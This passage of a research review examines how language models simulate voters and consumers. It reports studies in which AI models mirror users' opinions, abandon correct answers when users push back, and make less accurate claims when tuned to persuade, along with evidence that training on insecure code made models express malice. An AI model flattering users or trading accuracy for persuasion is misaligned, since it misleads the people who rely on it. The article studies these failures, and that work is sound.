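The base models already matched the user's views about 70% of the time. This may not be social agreement, because a document that opens with a conservative's life story usually goes on to express conservative opinions.

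Yang and colleagues stress that models reached at least 85% of their final sycophancy scores before preference training began. But with two options, a model that ignored the user would still agree with the user about half the time, so this ratio overstates the importance of the earlier stages. Of the points each model gained over its base model, preference training accounts for about a third for Tülu, a tenth for OLMo and none for SmolLM3. OLMo's largest jump, almost 12 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement is unlikely to explain it.

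But in another of their tests, when users pushed back against a correct answer, the base models abandoned it 59% to 78% of the time and the final models 43% to 68%. Post-training thus made these models more likely to share a user's opinions and less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, so a single "sycophancy" score can hide opposite changes.

The example conversations may already reflect raters' preferences, because developers often generate them with earlier chatbots that had preference training. The models are also small, and commercial developers may rely more heavily on preference data. Still, the results suggest that preference training is not the only source of mirroring and that fixing the ratings would not remove it.

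### One Assistant playing every part

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training refines a single character, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character it is. For instance, models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. On this theory, that happens because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general.

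The same logic could explain why a model has default political views. If training rewards patience, helpfulness and careful explanation, the model may also pick up the typical opinions of people who write that way. This extends the theory, which Marks and colleagues did not test on political views.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then averaged the activations over the replies in each role, which gave one point per role. The main direction in which these points differed had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other. The model's ordinary behavior lay close to the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations in ordinary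 behavior minus the average over all roles.

They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant's end, such as lawyer and researcher, because models often took on these roles while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba lab that developed it. After some steering away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering tended to make the models theatrical or mystical, so it is not a simple fix for a simulated voter who sounds like a chatbot.

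A model playing a rural voter may similarly take on the voter's label while keeping some of the Assistant's opinions. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it tested who the character was rather than the character's views on something like a tax. A farmer may also be different enough from the Assistant for the model to play the part fully.

Steering two base models along the axis made them more likely to complete sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. They also used more words like "friendly" and "helpful" to describe their traits. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant largely inherits its traits from helpful people in the training text. This single character could contribute to both default views and mirroring, because therapists and consultants are not a representative sample of voters, and friendly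 people tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

### The simpler account: a narrower range of outputs

Some of this needs no character at all. Post-training may only make some of the base model's outputs more likely and others less. In its simplest form, this amounts to sharpening, in which training raises the probability of each answer to some power k and rescales the results:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_start(answer)^k.

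If a base model's simulated rural voters oppose the tax 60% of the time and k = 3, sharpening raises that share to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) ≈ 77%. Sharpening could produce the uniform groups and some of the exaggerated differences described earlier. It can't change which answer is most common, so it doesn't explain a consistent political lean.

The formula of Shapira and colleagues is more flexible because it can favor a minority answer. But developers mostly apply rewards to the Assistant's replies. If a simulated voter's opinions lean the same way, the effect must have spread from the Assistant to the voter. Under the persona selection model, it spreads because the Assistant is playing the voter. A skeptic can reply that one network produces both, so training on the Assistant's replies will naturally affect the voter's.

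Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Outside the chat format, post-trained models behave much like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. But in another test, a user's message said they would flip a coin and ask for help with a harmless task about dice if it landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

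Sharpening can't turn an even split into 88 to 1. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues call this effect persona leakage, though they also list other explanations. Developers train models especially hard against requests like the one about poison, so the Assistant's views on a carbon tax may leak much less.

### The model's picture of the user

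A model can mirror the person asking only if information about that person affects its answer. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple detectors can read a chat model's estimates of the user's age, education and income from its activations. A later experiment altered the estimate of the user's education in Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, while keeping the text of the conversation the same. In each conversation, the user asked a grade-school math problem, the model answered correctly, and the user insisted on a wrong answer.

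| Steering | Share of 1,000 problems on which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Toward "educated" | 97% |
| Toward "uneducated" | 39% |

Steering in a random direction changed nothing, so the model's estimate of the user can cause agreement, at least in this old model. Deferring to an educated person is sensible when a question is hard, but here the user gave no reasons and the model had already solved the problem. In a smaller follow-up where the user was right and the model was wrong, the model was less likely to accept the correction when it estimated that the user was uneducated.

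Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven models of similar size, and with each question included a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

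The results are compatible if a claim of expertise hardly changes the model's internal estimate. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the models' activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped. Steering changes the estimate directly, possibly by more than any real conversation would. The studies also used different models and tasks, and the question isn't settled. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Anagnostidis and Bulian in which a source's authority did affect how easily models were swayed.

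A base model may also choose the user's answer partly because it is repeating what the prompt presents as correct. The seven models included Pythia and OPT, which had no preference training, and even the model that agreed least of the seven chose the user's wrong answer 46.6% of the time. But repetition can't be the whole cause, because "They believe" produced less agreement than "I believe" with the same answer, much as in *BASIL*.

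Newer models can infer details about a user without changing their answers to fit. In informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. But when both asked the same question about salary, it suggested $147,500 to one and $145,000 to the other. Small cues did change book recommendations. Requests with a smiling emoji were more likely to bring romance novels, and blunt requests were more likely to bring science fiction.

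One guess is that post-training discourages models from using inferred traits when doing so would look like discrimination and allows it when it would look like good service. The tests were too small to establish this, and they didn't cover political questions. Telling a Republican that rural voters share Republican views could look like either.

A model's reply may depend as much on what the user seems to want as on who the user seems to be. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models describe the person behind a message. When the message asked for personal advice, the most frequent two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". Steering open-weight models away from the assumption that users wanted validation or emotional support made their replies less validating. On factual questions, steering had weak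 and inconsistent effects. Asking for an estimate of public opinion is more like asking a factual question than asking for personal advice, so assumptions about what the user wants probably affect the reply less when a campaign worker asks for percentages.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the estimate to the training text, in which people mostly talk to other people. They tested 48 messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. Participants thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time when the message was for a person, but expected such support 58% of the time when it was for an AI. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may explain part of the gap, but a further test with more closely matched questions found a difference in the same direction.

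Explicit information about the user has a clearer effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the match between profile and question, not just to extra text. The profiles were synthetic, and real ones may be vaguer.

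### Which causes explain which errors

Default views fit best with causes that don't depend on who is asking. Text written by outsiders distorts how the model portrays particular groups, sharpening makes its answers for each group too uniform, and rewards for the Assistant's replies can shift its answers for all groups in the same direction. It is still unclear whether that shift works through a character or a more general change in the network.

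To mirror the person asking, a model needs information about them and a learned tendency to fit its answers to them. The information is what the prompt reveals and what the model infers from it. The tendency could come from pretraining, since base models already continue a text in the same spirit, from post-training, which can reward agreement, or from both. A model may infer a lot about the asker and still not mirror them, as in the salary test, if training hasn't taught it to use that information.

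An experiment to separate the causes could start from a fully open model whose developers have published every training stage, as Yang and colleagues did. Researchers would run the crossed design at each stage, with several target populations, opposing askers and survey questions newer than the training text. They would then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Result that would support the cause |
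|---|---|
| Add training text labeled with its authors' own group | Simulated groups move toward what members say, and the asker effect stays the same |
| Balance the preference data so that agreeing replies win half the time | The asker effect shrinks, and default views stay the same |
| Steer away from the Assistant while the model plays a voter | The voter's answers move away from the model's default views |
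| Steer the estimate of the asker's politics without changing the prompt | Estimates for the named population move toward the asker's side |

To tell sharpening from leakage, the researchers would need questions on which a group's majority disagrees with the Assistant. Suppose the base model's simulated rural voters oppose the tax 60% of the time, while the Assistant favors it. Sharpening during post-training would raise that figure, to 77% in the earlier example, while leakage would lower it. On questions where the majority and the Assistant agree, both would push the answers in the same direction, so the test could not distinguish them.

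## Predicting how an audience will react to a message

A campaign that has drafted a message about a carbon tax wants to know how many voters the message would win over. To forecast that, a model has to estimate what voters think now and how far the message will move them. If the campaign wants to improve the message, the model also has to predict which part of it moves voters.

Suppose an experiment shows the message to a random half of a sample of rural voters, and two models try to predict the result:

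| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural voters | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Model A | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| Model B | 55% | 58% | 3 points |

Model A describes current opinion almost perfectly but predicts three times the message's actual effect. Model B is 15 points off on current opinion but predicts the effect exactly, because the same error appears in both of its figures and cancels out. Checking them against an ordinary poll would favor Model A, even though Model B better predicts how the audience will react.

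Political messages often change opinions only slightly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that reading a 200-word political message moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Even the best recent model's typical error on new poll questions is about that large, so it could hide or double such an effect if it didn't cancel out between the predictions with and without the message.

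A model can also predict a message's effect correctly, but for the wrong reason. Its prediction may be based on a line about rebates when people are responding to the message's local sponsor. A campaign that relies on the model's reasoning will then expand the wrong part of the message.

### Starting views and final views

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the United Kingdom. The participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they then read three comments from a Reddit forum and rated the statement again. Each model role-played each participant, given that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting view, as well as the same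 comments.

The table shows the errors in the predicted final views, measured in steps on a five-point scale. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average error but not in the typical error, which is based only on their size.

| Model | Average error (human minus model) | Typical error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
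| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average error was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. But GPT-5 Mini, which had the smallest average error, was among the least accurate for individuals. The task was also easier than it sounds, because people often kept their starting view. A program that just repeated that view would have been right about many of them.

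The models did much worse when they had to infer people's starting views from the rest of the persona. None of the six produced a realistic distribution, mainly because they gave too few people strong opinions. When they predicted final views from these inferred views, all six showed a significant bias. Removing demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. A campaign would therefore probably gain more from asking its voters their current views than from describing them in greater detail.

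Even with the real starting views, the models' answers shifted more often than people's did, but by smaller steps. Suppose a message moves 15% of real voters two steps, from "disagree" to "agree", while a model predicts that 30% will move one step, from "disagree" to "neutral". The average change is the same, but none of the simulated voters are won over, compared with 15% of the real ones.

The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. For all six models, the correlation between the model's ranking of the three comments and the matching participant's was close to zero. People disagreed a good deal about the comments, so a model could only have done well by predicting individual tastes. Instead, each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was playing.

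### Moving away from the wording

Pohl and colleagues also found a counterexample to simple mirroring. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw each statement in reverse, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." If models simply moved toward the wording in the prompt, their support for a basic income should have held up better when the statement was in favor of it. In two models the opposite happened:

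| | Change in support after a statement in favor | Change in support after a statement against |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 |

Averaged over the two wordings, support fell by about 0.3 in both models and 0.4 among people. The models got the overall effect of the comments roughly right, but added a reaction to the statement that people didn't have. Gemini and Llama showed the same pattern on weight-loss drugs. The other three models showed no significant effect on any topic.

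Perhaps a model predicts rebuttals when a bold claim is followed by other people's comments. The statement was a survey item, not the asker's opinion, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that models adapt to askers who reveal their politics. But researchers can't correct for a prompt's wording by assuming that the answers always lean toward it.

### Accurate attitudes, inaccurate effects

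Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested predicted effects on a far larger scale, using an experiment that assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group. Some interventions gave reasons, such as the share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause climate change. Some appealed to social norms, and others asked people to imagine something, for instance by writing a letter to a future generation. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and performance on a task that let them plant up to eight trees.

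The models matched attitudes fairly well. Their average error in estimating a country's belief in climate change was below one point on a 100-point scale, and for policy support it ranged from about half a point to 8.6 points. They were worse at ranking the countries, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.39. For tree planting, two models' estimates were too high, by 8 and 14 points, and the third's was too low by 13.

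All three models mispredicted the effects of the interventions by about 9 points on average. Some of this error comes from sampling noise in the benchmark, because the experiment had only about 80 people per intervention in each country (59,508 / (62 × 12)). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfect forecast would differ from the measured effect. But chance can't explain errors that go in the same direction across many countries. GPT-4o mini overestimated the effect on belief by 10 points for imagination exercises, 8 for reasons and 3 for social norms. The exercises may be especially hard to simulate because their effect depends on what a person experiences while doing them, and the prompt contains only the instructions.

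Ordinary regressions on the same personal characteristics had errors of just over 4 points. They had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from people who had received each intervention. A campaign with a new message has no such answers, so it couldn't use these regressions in place of a language model. The comparison does show that the effects were predictable from the data.

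Changing the prompt improved some predictions and worsened others. One prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It cut GPT-4o mini's error for effects on belief from 12.5 to 3.9 points, but slightly raised the model's error for tree planting, from 8.4 to 8.7. Another prompt, which included the real answers of six similar people, made the ranking of countries much more accurate but raised Claude's error for effects on tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

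Tree planting was hard to predict partly because the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's answers it was 0.39, and the prompt that asked for reasoning raised it to 0.75. A simulation like this could badly mislead a campaign that wants donations or votes, because it would overestimate how many of the people who come to agree with the campaign also act.

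How well GPT-4o mini predicted attitudes in a country was also a poor guide to how well it predicted effects there. The ten countries where it predicted individual answers best and the ten where it predicted effects best had two countries in common. Two lists picked at random would share 1.6 on average.

These were small, older models, though Li and Ji found similar patterns in two other climate experiments. The results can be consistent with GPT-4's high correlations on the 70 survey experiments described earlier, because exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 6 points. A campaign could still use such a model to pick the best of the three messages, but not to judge whether any of them was worth paying for.

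### Giving in to peers and to arguments

Two other studies from 2026 examined what influences a simulated person. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested conformity. In the original experiment, people rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own ratings. Twelve open-weight models repeated the task, simulating 341 of these people from their demographic details and personality scores.

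The twins' starting beliefs differed significantly from the participants' in 10 of the 12 models. The models that reason before answering tended to disagree strongly with the statements. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been answering from their own knowledge instead of as the participant. To measure conformity, the researchers correlated each person's change of belief with the gap between their starting belief and their peers' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the models, significantly so for eight, and the highest was 0.55.

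This suggests that most of the models conform too much, but the comparison is uncertain because of the twins' wrong starting beliefs. A twin that starts at an extreme its human counterpart doesn't hold has further to move toward the same peers. Giving each twin its counterpart's real starting beliefs, as Pohl and colleagues did, would remove that difference in starting points.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) examined whether a model's role affects how easily it is persuaded. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models judged every reply, once while playing the person who wrote the post and once as an outside observer.

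In the first role, the models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the observer's role, all eight were more likely to miss a successful reply than to accept an unsuccessful one, at least five of them by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most between roles. It judged about 80% of replies persuasive as the writer and about 20% as the observer, while the true share was 50%, but its overall error rate hardly changed.

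Chen and colleagues connect the first-person result with sycophancy, since a model playing the writer receives the argument directly and may agree with it too readily. Three of the models were too resistant to persuasion even in that role, so this can't be a general rule. A campaign's message could appear to succeed or fail depending on whether the prompt begins "You are a voter" or "Predict how a voter will react". Asking for a third-person estimate generally improves predictions of what people think, but it did not solve the problem of predicting whether they would change their minds.

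The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. People were more likely to accept replies that brought in material far from the original post, while the models favored replies that stayed close to it. The models gave too much weight to credentials and personal experience. They also seemed to give too little to emotional appeals, although purely emotional replies made up only 1% of the sample. The data contained no personal details about the writers, and simulations that include them might be more accurate.

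### Persuading people without understanding them

If models predict reactions this poorly, it is surprising that their messages persuade anyone. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from what they believe and want.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target cares about three outcomes, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, but doesn't know all of the proposals' effects on them. The target switches to the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but prefers a different one if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader therefore has to know what the target knows and wants before choosing what to reveal.

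In the first experiment the target was a bot that always chose the best option on the facts it had, answered questions honestly and never volunteered anything. In the other two, the targets were people, who first played a role with assigned preferences and then acted on their own. These are the shares of games that each persuader won:

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | Humans, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind revealed | Humans, target's mind revealed |
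|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did no better than chance against the bot when it had to find out the bot's beliefs and preferences. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and disclosed about twice as many facts. When the targets were real people, o3 won more often than the human persuaders, but the difference was statistically significant only when the game revealed the target's beliefs and preferences.

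People were easier to persuade than the bot, for reasons that had little to do with o3's insight. They told o3 what they wanted to know without being asked. When two options looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. Moore and colleagues calculated that in games where people role-played targets whose mental states were hidden from o3, the facts it disclosed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

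The last experiment is the closest to real persuasion but provides the weakest evidence. The researchers excluded 224 of its 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences inferred from a survey, so o3's figure of 94% comes from only 18 games. The first experiment doesn't prove that o3 lacks theory of mind, since poor planning over several turns could produce the same failure. Still, a model's success at persuading people is not evidence that it can predict how they will react.

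### How much does personalization add?

o3 did much better in the game when it had information about the bot's mental state, but telling a model about its audience has made much less difference elsewhere. In the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British participants each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. In some conversations, the model was given the participant's starting attitude and their explanation of it. In others, the model had been trained on such information together with details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points to an average persuasive effect of 8.5, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

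Personalization can help only to the extent that different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the best general message moves one half of the public by 9 points and the other half by 8, and a special version would move the second half by 9. Perfect targeting then raises the average effect from 8.5 to 9. The game was unusual because a fact that persuaded one target could dissuade another.

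Smaller trials have found similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they accepted that later models or other methods might show one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that those experiments, with nearly 3,700 Americans, moved views by about 2.5 to 4 points.

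However, in one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and offered more money to the politicians who used them. The effect on donations was modest. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another gave about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

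Ratings alone would have been weaker evidence than donations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of charity conversations in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave.

Targeting the wrong person can be worse than not targeting at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for a group the reader didn't belong to raised less than generic appeals in both of its studies. Correctly targeted appeals beat generic ones in only one of them. If a correct match gains g and a wrong one loses l, targeting pays only when the share of correct matches is above

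l / (g + l).

For example, if the gain is 0.4 points and the loss is 1 point, the campaign must match more than 71% of readers correctly. An accurate mailing list may not be enough, because a model that stereotypes rural voters could write a message that few of them recognize as meant for them.

### Messages for men, women, the young and the old

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examined how models write when a prompt names the audience. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote short messages supporting either clean energy or fossil fuels for men or women in four age groups. Most of the analysis used 1,320 messages whose prompts also gave a U.S. region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy.

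All three models wrote with more certainty for men than for women, using words like "will" and "must" more often relative to words like "might" and "could". The difference was modest, between 0.12 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The adjectives most typical of messages for women included "warm", "beautiful" and "friendly", while those for men included "smart" and "effective". In a smaller set of 48 messages without themes or regions, words such as "kind" and "caring" were more common in messages for people over 65. Messages for younger people tended to use more progressive language. One message told older men that clean energy would save them "cash for fishing trips".

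Islam combined certainty, commands and verbs that suggest control into an index of persuasive language. Messages for men scored higher than messages for women in GPT-4o and Llama, with no clear difference in Mistral. No readers took part, so the index measures how forceful the writing is, not whether it persuades people. Women may find the softer messages more, less or equally persuasive.

A campaign might try to settle this by showing both versions to simulated women, but the model may favor the softer version because of the same stereotype that produced it. Using a different model as the judge might not help much, since the eight models in the study by Chen and colleagues agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. The campaign would have to test the versions on real women, randomly assigned to see one or the other.

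## Using simulated audiences in research

Companies already sell simulated audiences to manufacturers and campaigns. The carbon-tax campaign could buy a simulated poll of rural voters, a simulated discussion among eight of them, or a ranking of its draft slogans.

One such product is Pollitics, which its makers describe in *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) as a "virtual polling platform that replaces human survey panels". Pollitics generates a population from official statistics, has a language model answer the customer's question as each simulated person, and adds up the answers. Petit and Pachot report results close to those of human polls for broad questions that don't depend on recent events.

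MeasuringU's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* lists the advantages that attract buyers, such as lower costs, results within hours or days, and access to hard-to-recruit people. Bain & Company's *How Synthetic Customers Bring Companies Closer to the Real Ones* recommends using simulated customers to refine a marketing campaign before paying for media, but warns that they can't simply replace real ones.

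### Testing products on simulated consumers

The strongest evidence for simulated-audience products comes from concept tests, in which a company describes a possible product and asks people how likely they are to buy it. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 such surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 American participants in total. The researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and had them answer as the participants, given details such as age and income.

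When the models had to give a rating from 1 to 5, they mostly chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the models reply in a sentence or two and turned each reply into a set of probabilities. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, to measure how similar the reply was to five reference statements, one for each rating. The probability of rating r is proportional to

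sᵣ − s_min,

where sᵣ is the reply's similarity to the statement for that rating and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities. If the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60, the differences are 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%, for an average rating of 4.0.

| How GPT-4o answered | Ranking score | Similarity to the human distribution |
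|---|---|---|
| With a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| In text, which GPT-4o then converted to a number | 85% | 0.72 |
| In text, compared with reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |

The similarity in the last column is 1 minus the largest gap between the human and simulated running totals, so 0.88 means the largest gap averages 12 percentage points.

The 90% is a measure of how well the simulation ranked the products. The human averages were all close to 4, so even two groups of real people would have ranked the products somewhat differently. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's participants into random halves and calculated

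ranking score = (correlation between simulated and human averages) / (correlation between the two human halves).

If the halves correlate at 0.64, a score of 90% means that the simulated averages correlate with the human ones at 0.58, not that 90% of the simulated answers were right.

The researchers treat the correlation between the halves as the maximum attainable, but a simulation could exceed it. Both halves contain sampling noise. A simulated panel can contain much less, because each simulated consumer contributes a whole set of probabilities. If the halves correlate at 0.64, a noise-free simulation that matched every product's true average rating would correlate with a human half at √0.64 = 0.80 and score 125%, so a score of 90% is further from perfect than it sounds.

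The score also doesn't measure sales, because the surveys recorded only what people said they would buy. It doesn't test whether the simulated differences between products are the right size, either. The simulated averages were much more spread out than the human ones, so a company could overestimate how much better one product is than another.

Without demographic details, Gemini's ranking score fell from 92% to 50%, although its answers matched the human distribution even more closely, with a similarity of 0.91. A company that checked only the distribution would have picked the version that was worse at ranking products. Some of the benefit of demographic details may have come from differences between the surveys' participants rather than the products. If one survey included more people with money problems, the details would have lowered its simulated average along with its human one. But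 this can't explain the whole result, because a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys, using demographics and broad product features, scored 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o.

Seven of the nine authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, and both companies could profit from a cheaper substitute for consumer surveys. The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys and acknowledge that the statements may work less well on others. The result is good evidence that models can help rank familiar kinds of product, but a fair test of the 90% figure would use the same statements on new surveys.

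### Do simulated users praise everything?

A common complaint about simulated users is that they like whatever they are shown. Much of the support comes from one test by Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, a user-research firm. Rosala and Moran compared real people's answers with those of ChatGPT and a commercial product called Synthetic Users, according to ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024). In ZURB's account, the simulated users said they had finished all their online courses, whereas real people gave answers like "three out of seven". Radical Product adds that the simulated users praised ideas that real users questioned.

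The Nielsen Norman Group test is weak evidence that simulated users praise everything. It covered three studies with tools from 2024, and the company has a financial interest in research with real users. The study by Maier and colleagues is evidence against this, since its simulated consumers rated the less attractive products lower than people did. Simulated users may flatter more in open conversation than when asked directly about buying.

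*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. The simulated customers stayed interested in cases where the real customers lost interest, though they weren't uniformly too agreeable. A company relying on them could therefore get a plausible average but fail to identify the customers it was about to lose.

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) examined where people click to complete a task on a screen. When a label clearly matched the task, the model predicted the click the designer intended better than it predicted real users' clicks. Real users' common mistakes were missing from the simulated data or appeared only as outliers. Designers relying on such a test would think their page works when many real users are getting lost.

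### When a party may use a simulated focus group

In a focus group, usually six to ten people discuss a topic while a researcher observes how they respond to one another. *Focus Agent* (2024) simulated such discussions and found that they included opinions similar to those of human participants. But Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues point out in *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026) that the simulated participants often repeated themselves, expressed stereotyped views and soon ran out of new ideas.

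Novelli and colleagues propose rules for political parties that depend first on the purpose of the group. If a party wants to learn how voters form and negotiate their views in conversation, they say it always needs a group of real people. Software can help prepare the discussion or analyze it, but simulated voters can't replace the participants. If the party only wants to compare messages or look for weaknesses in them, a simulation may help, with requirements that rise with the cost of a mistake:

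| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal exploration, such as making a rough shortlist | Personas written in a prompt, or simulations built on real data |
| Limited and reversible decisions, such as drafting answers to common questions | Simulations built on real data, ideally corrected with quick feedback from people |
| Paid advertising, targeting and other high-stakes uses | Simulations corrected with feedback from people, plus live groups or experiments before the message goes out |

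They would forbid three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, adjusting messages to discourage groups from voting, and refining disinformation.

The rules are a proposal, illustrated with an invented campaign. They are based on the assumption that simulations with more real data deserve more trust, which the mixed results with digital twins only partly support. According to the rules, simulations are also well suited to comparing messages, but the evidence on that is mixed too. GPT-4 predicted the relative effects of many survey experiments well, while newer models failed to predict which comments individual people would find convincing.

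Novelli and colleagues also identify risks that better accuracy wouldn't remove. When simulations are cheap, a party faction can keep running them until one supports its position. Staff who rarely work with real groups may also lose the ability to interpret them, for instance to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm.

### Training a model on survey results

Researchers who want more accurate simulations can fine-tune a model on past survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, using 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. The training penalized a model for giving too little probability to answers that many people in a group had chosen, so the model could not minimize the penalty by always giving the most common answer.

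The researchers then tested the models on Pew questions they had left out of the training and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the groups' real answers for the largest model:

| | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
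| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

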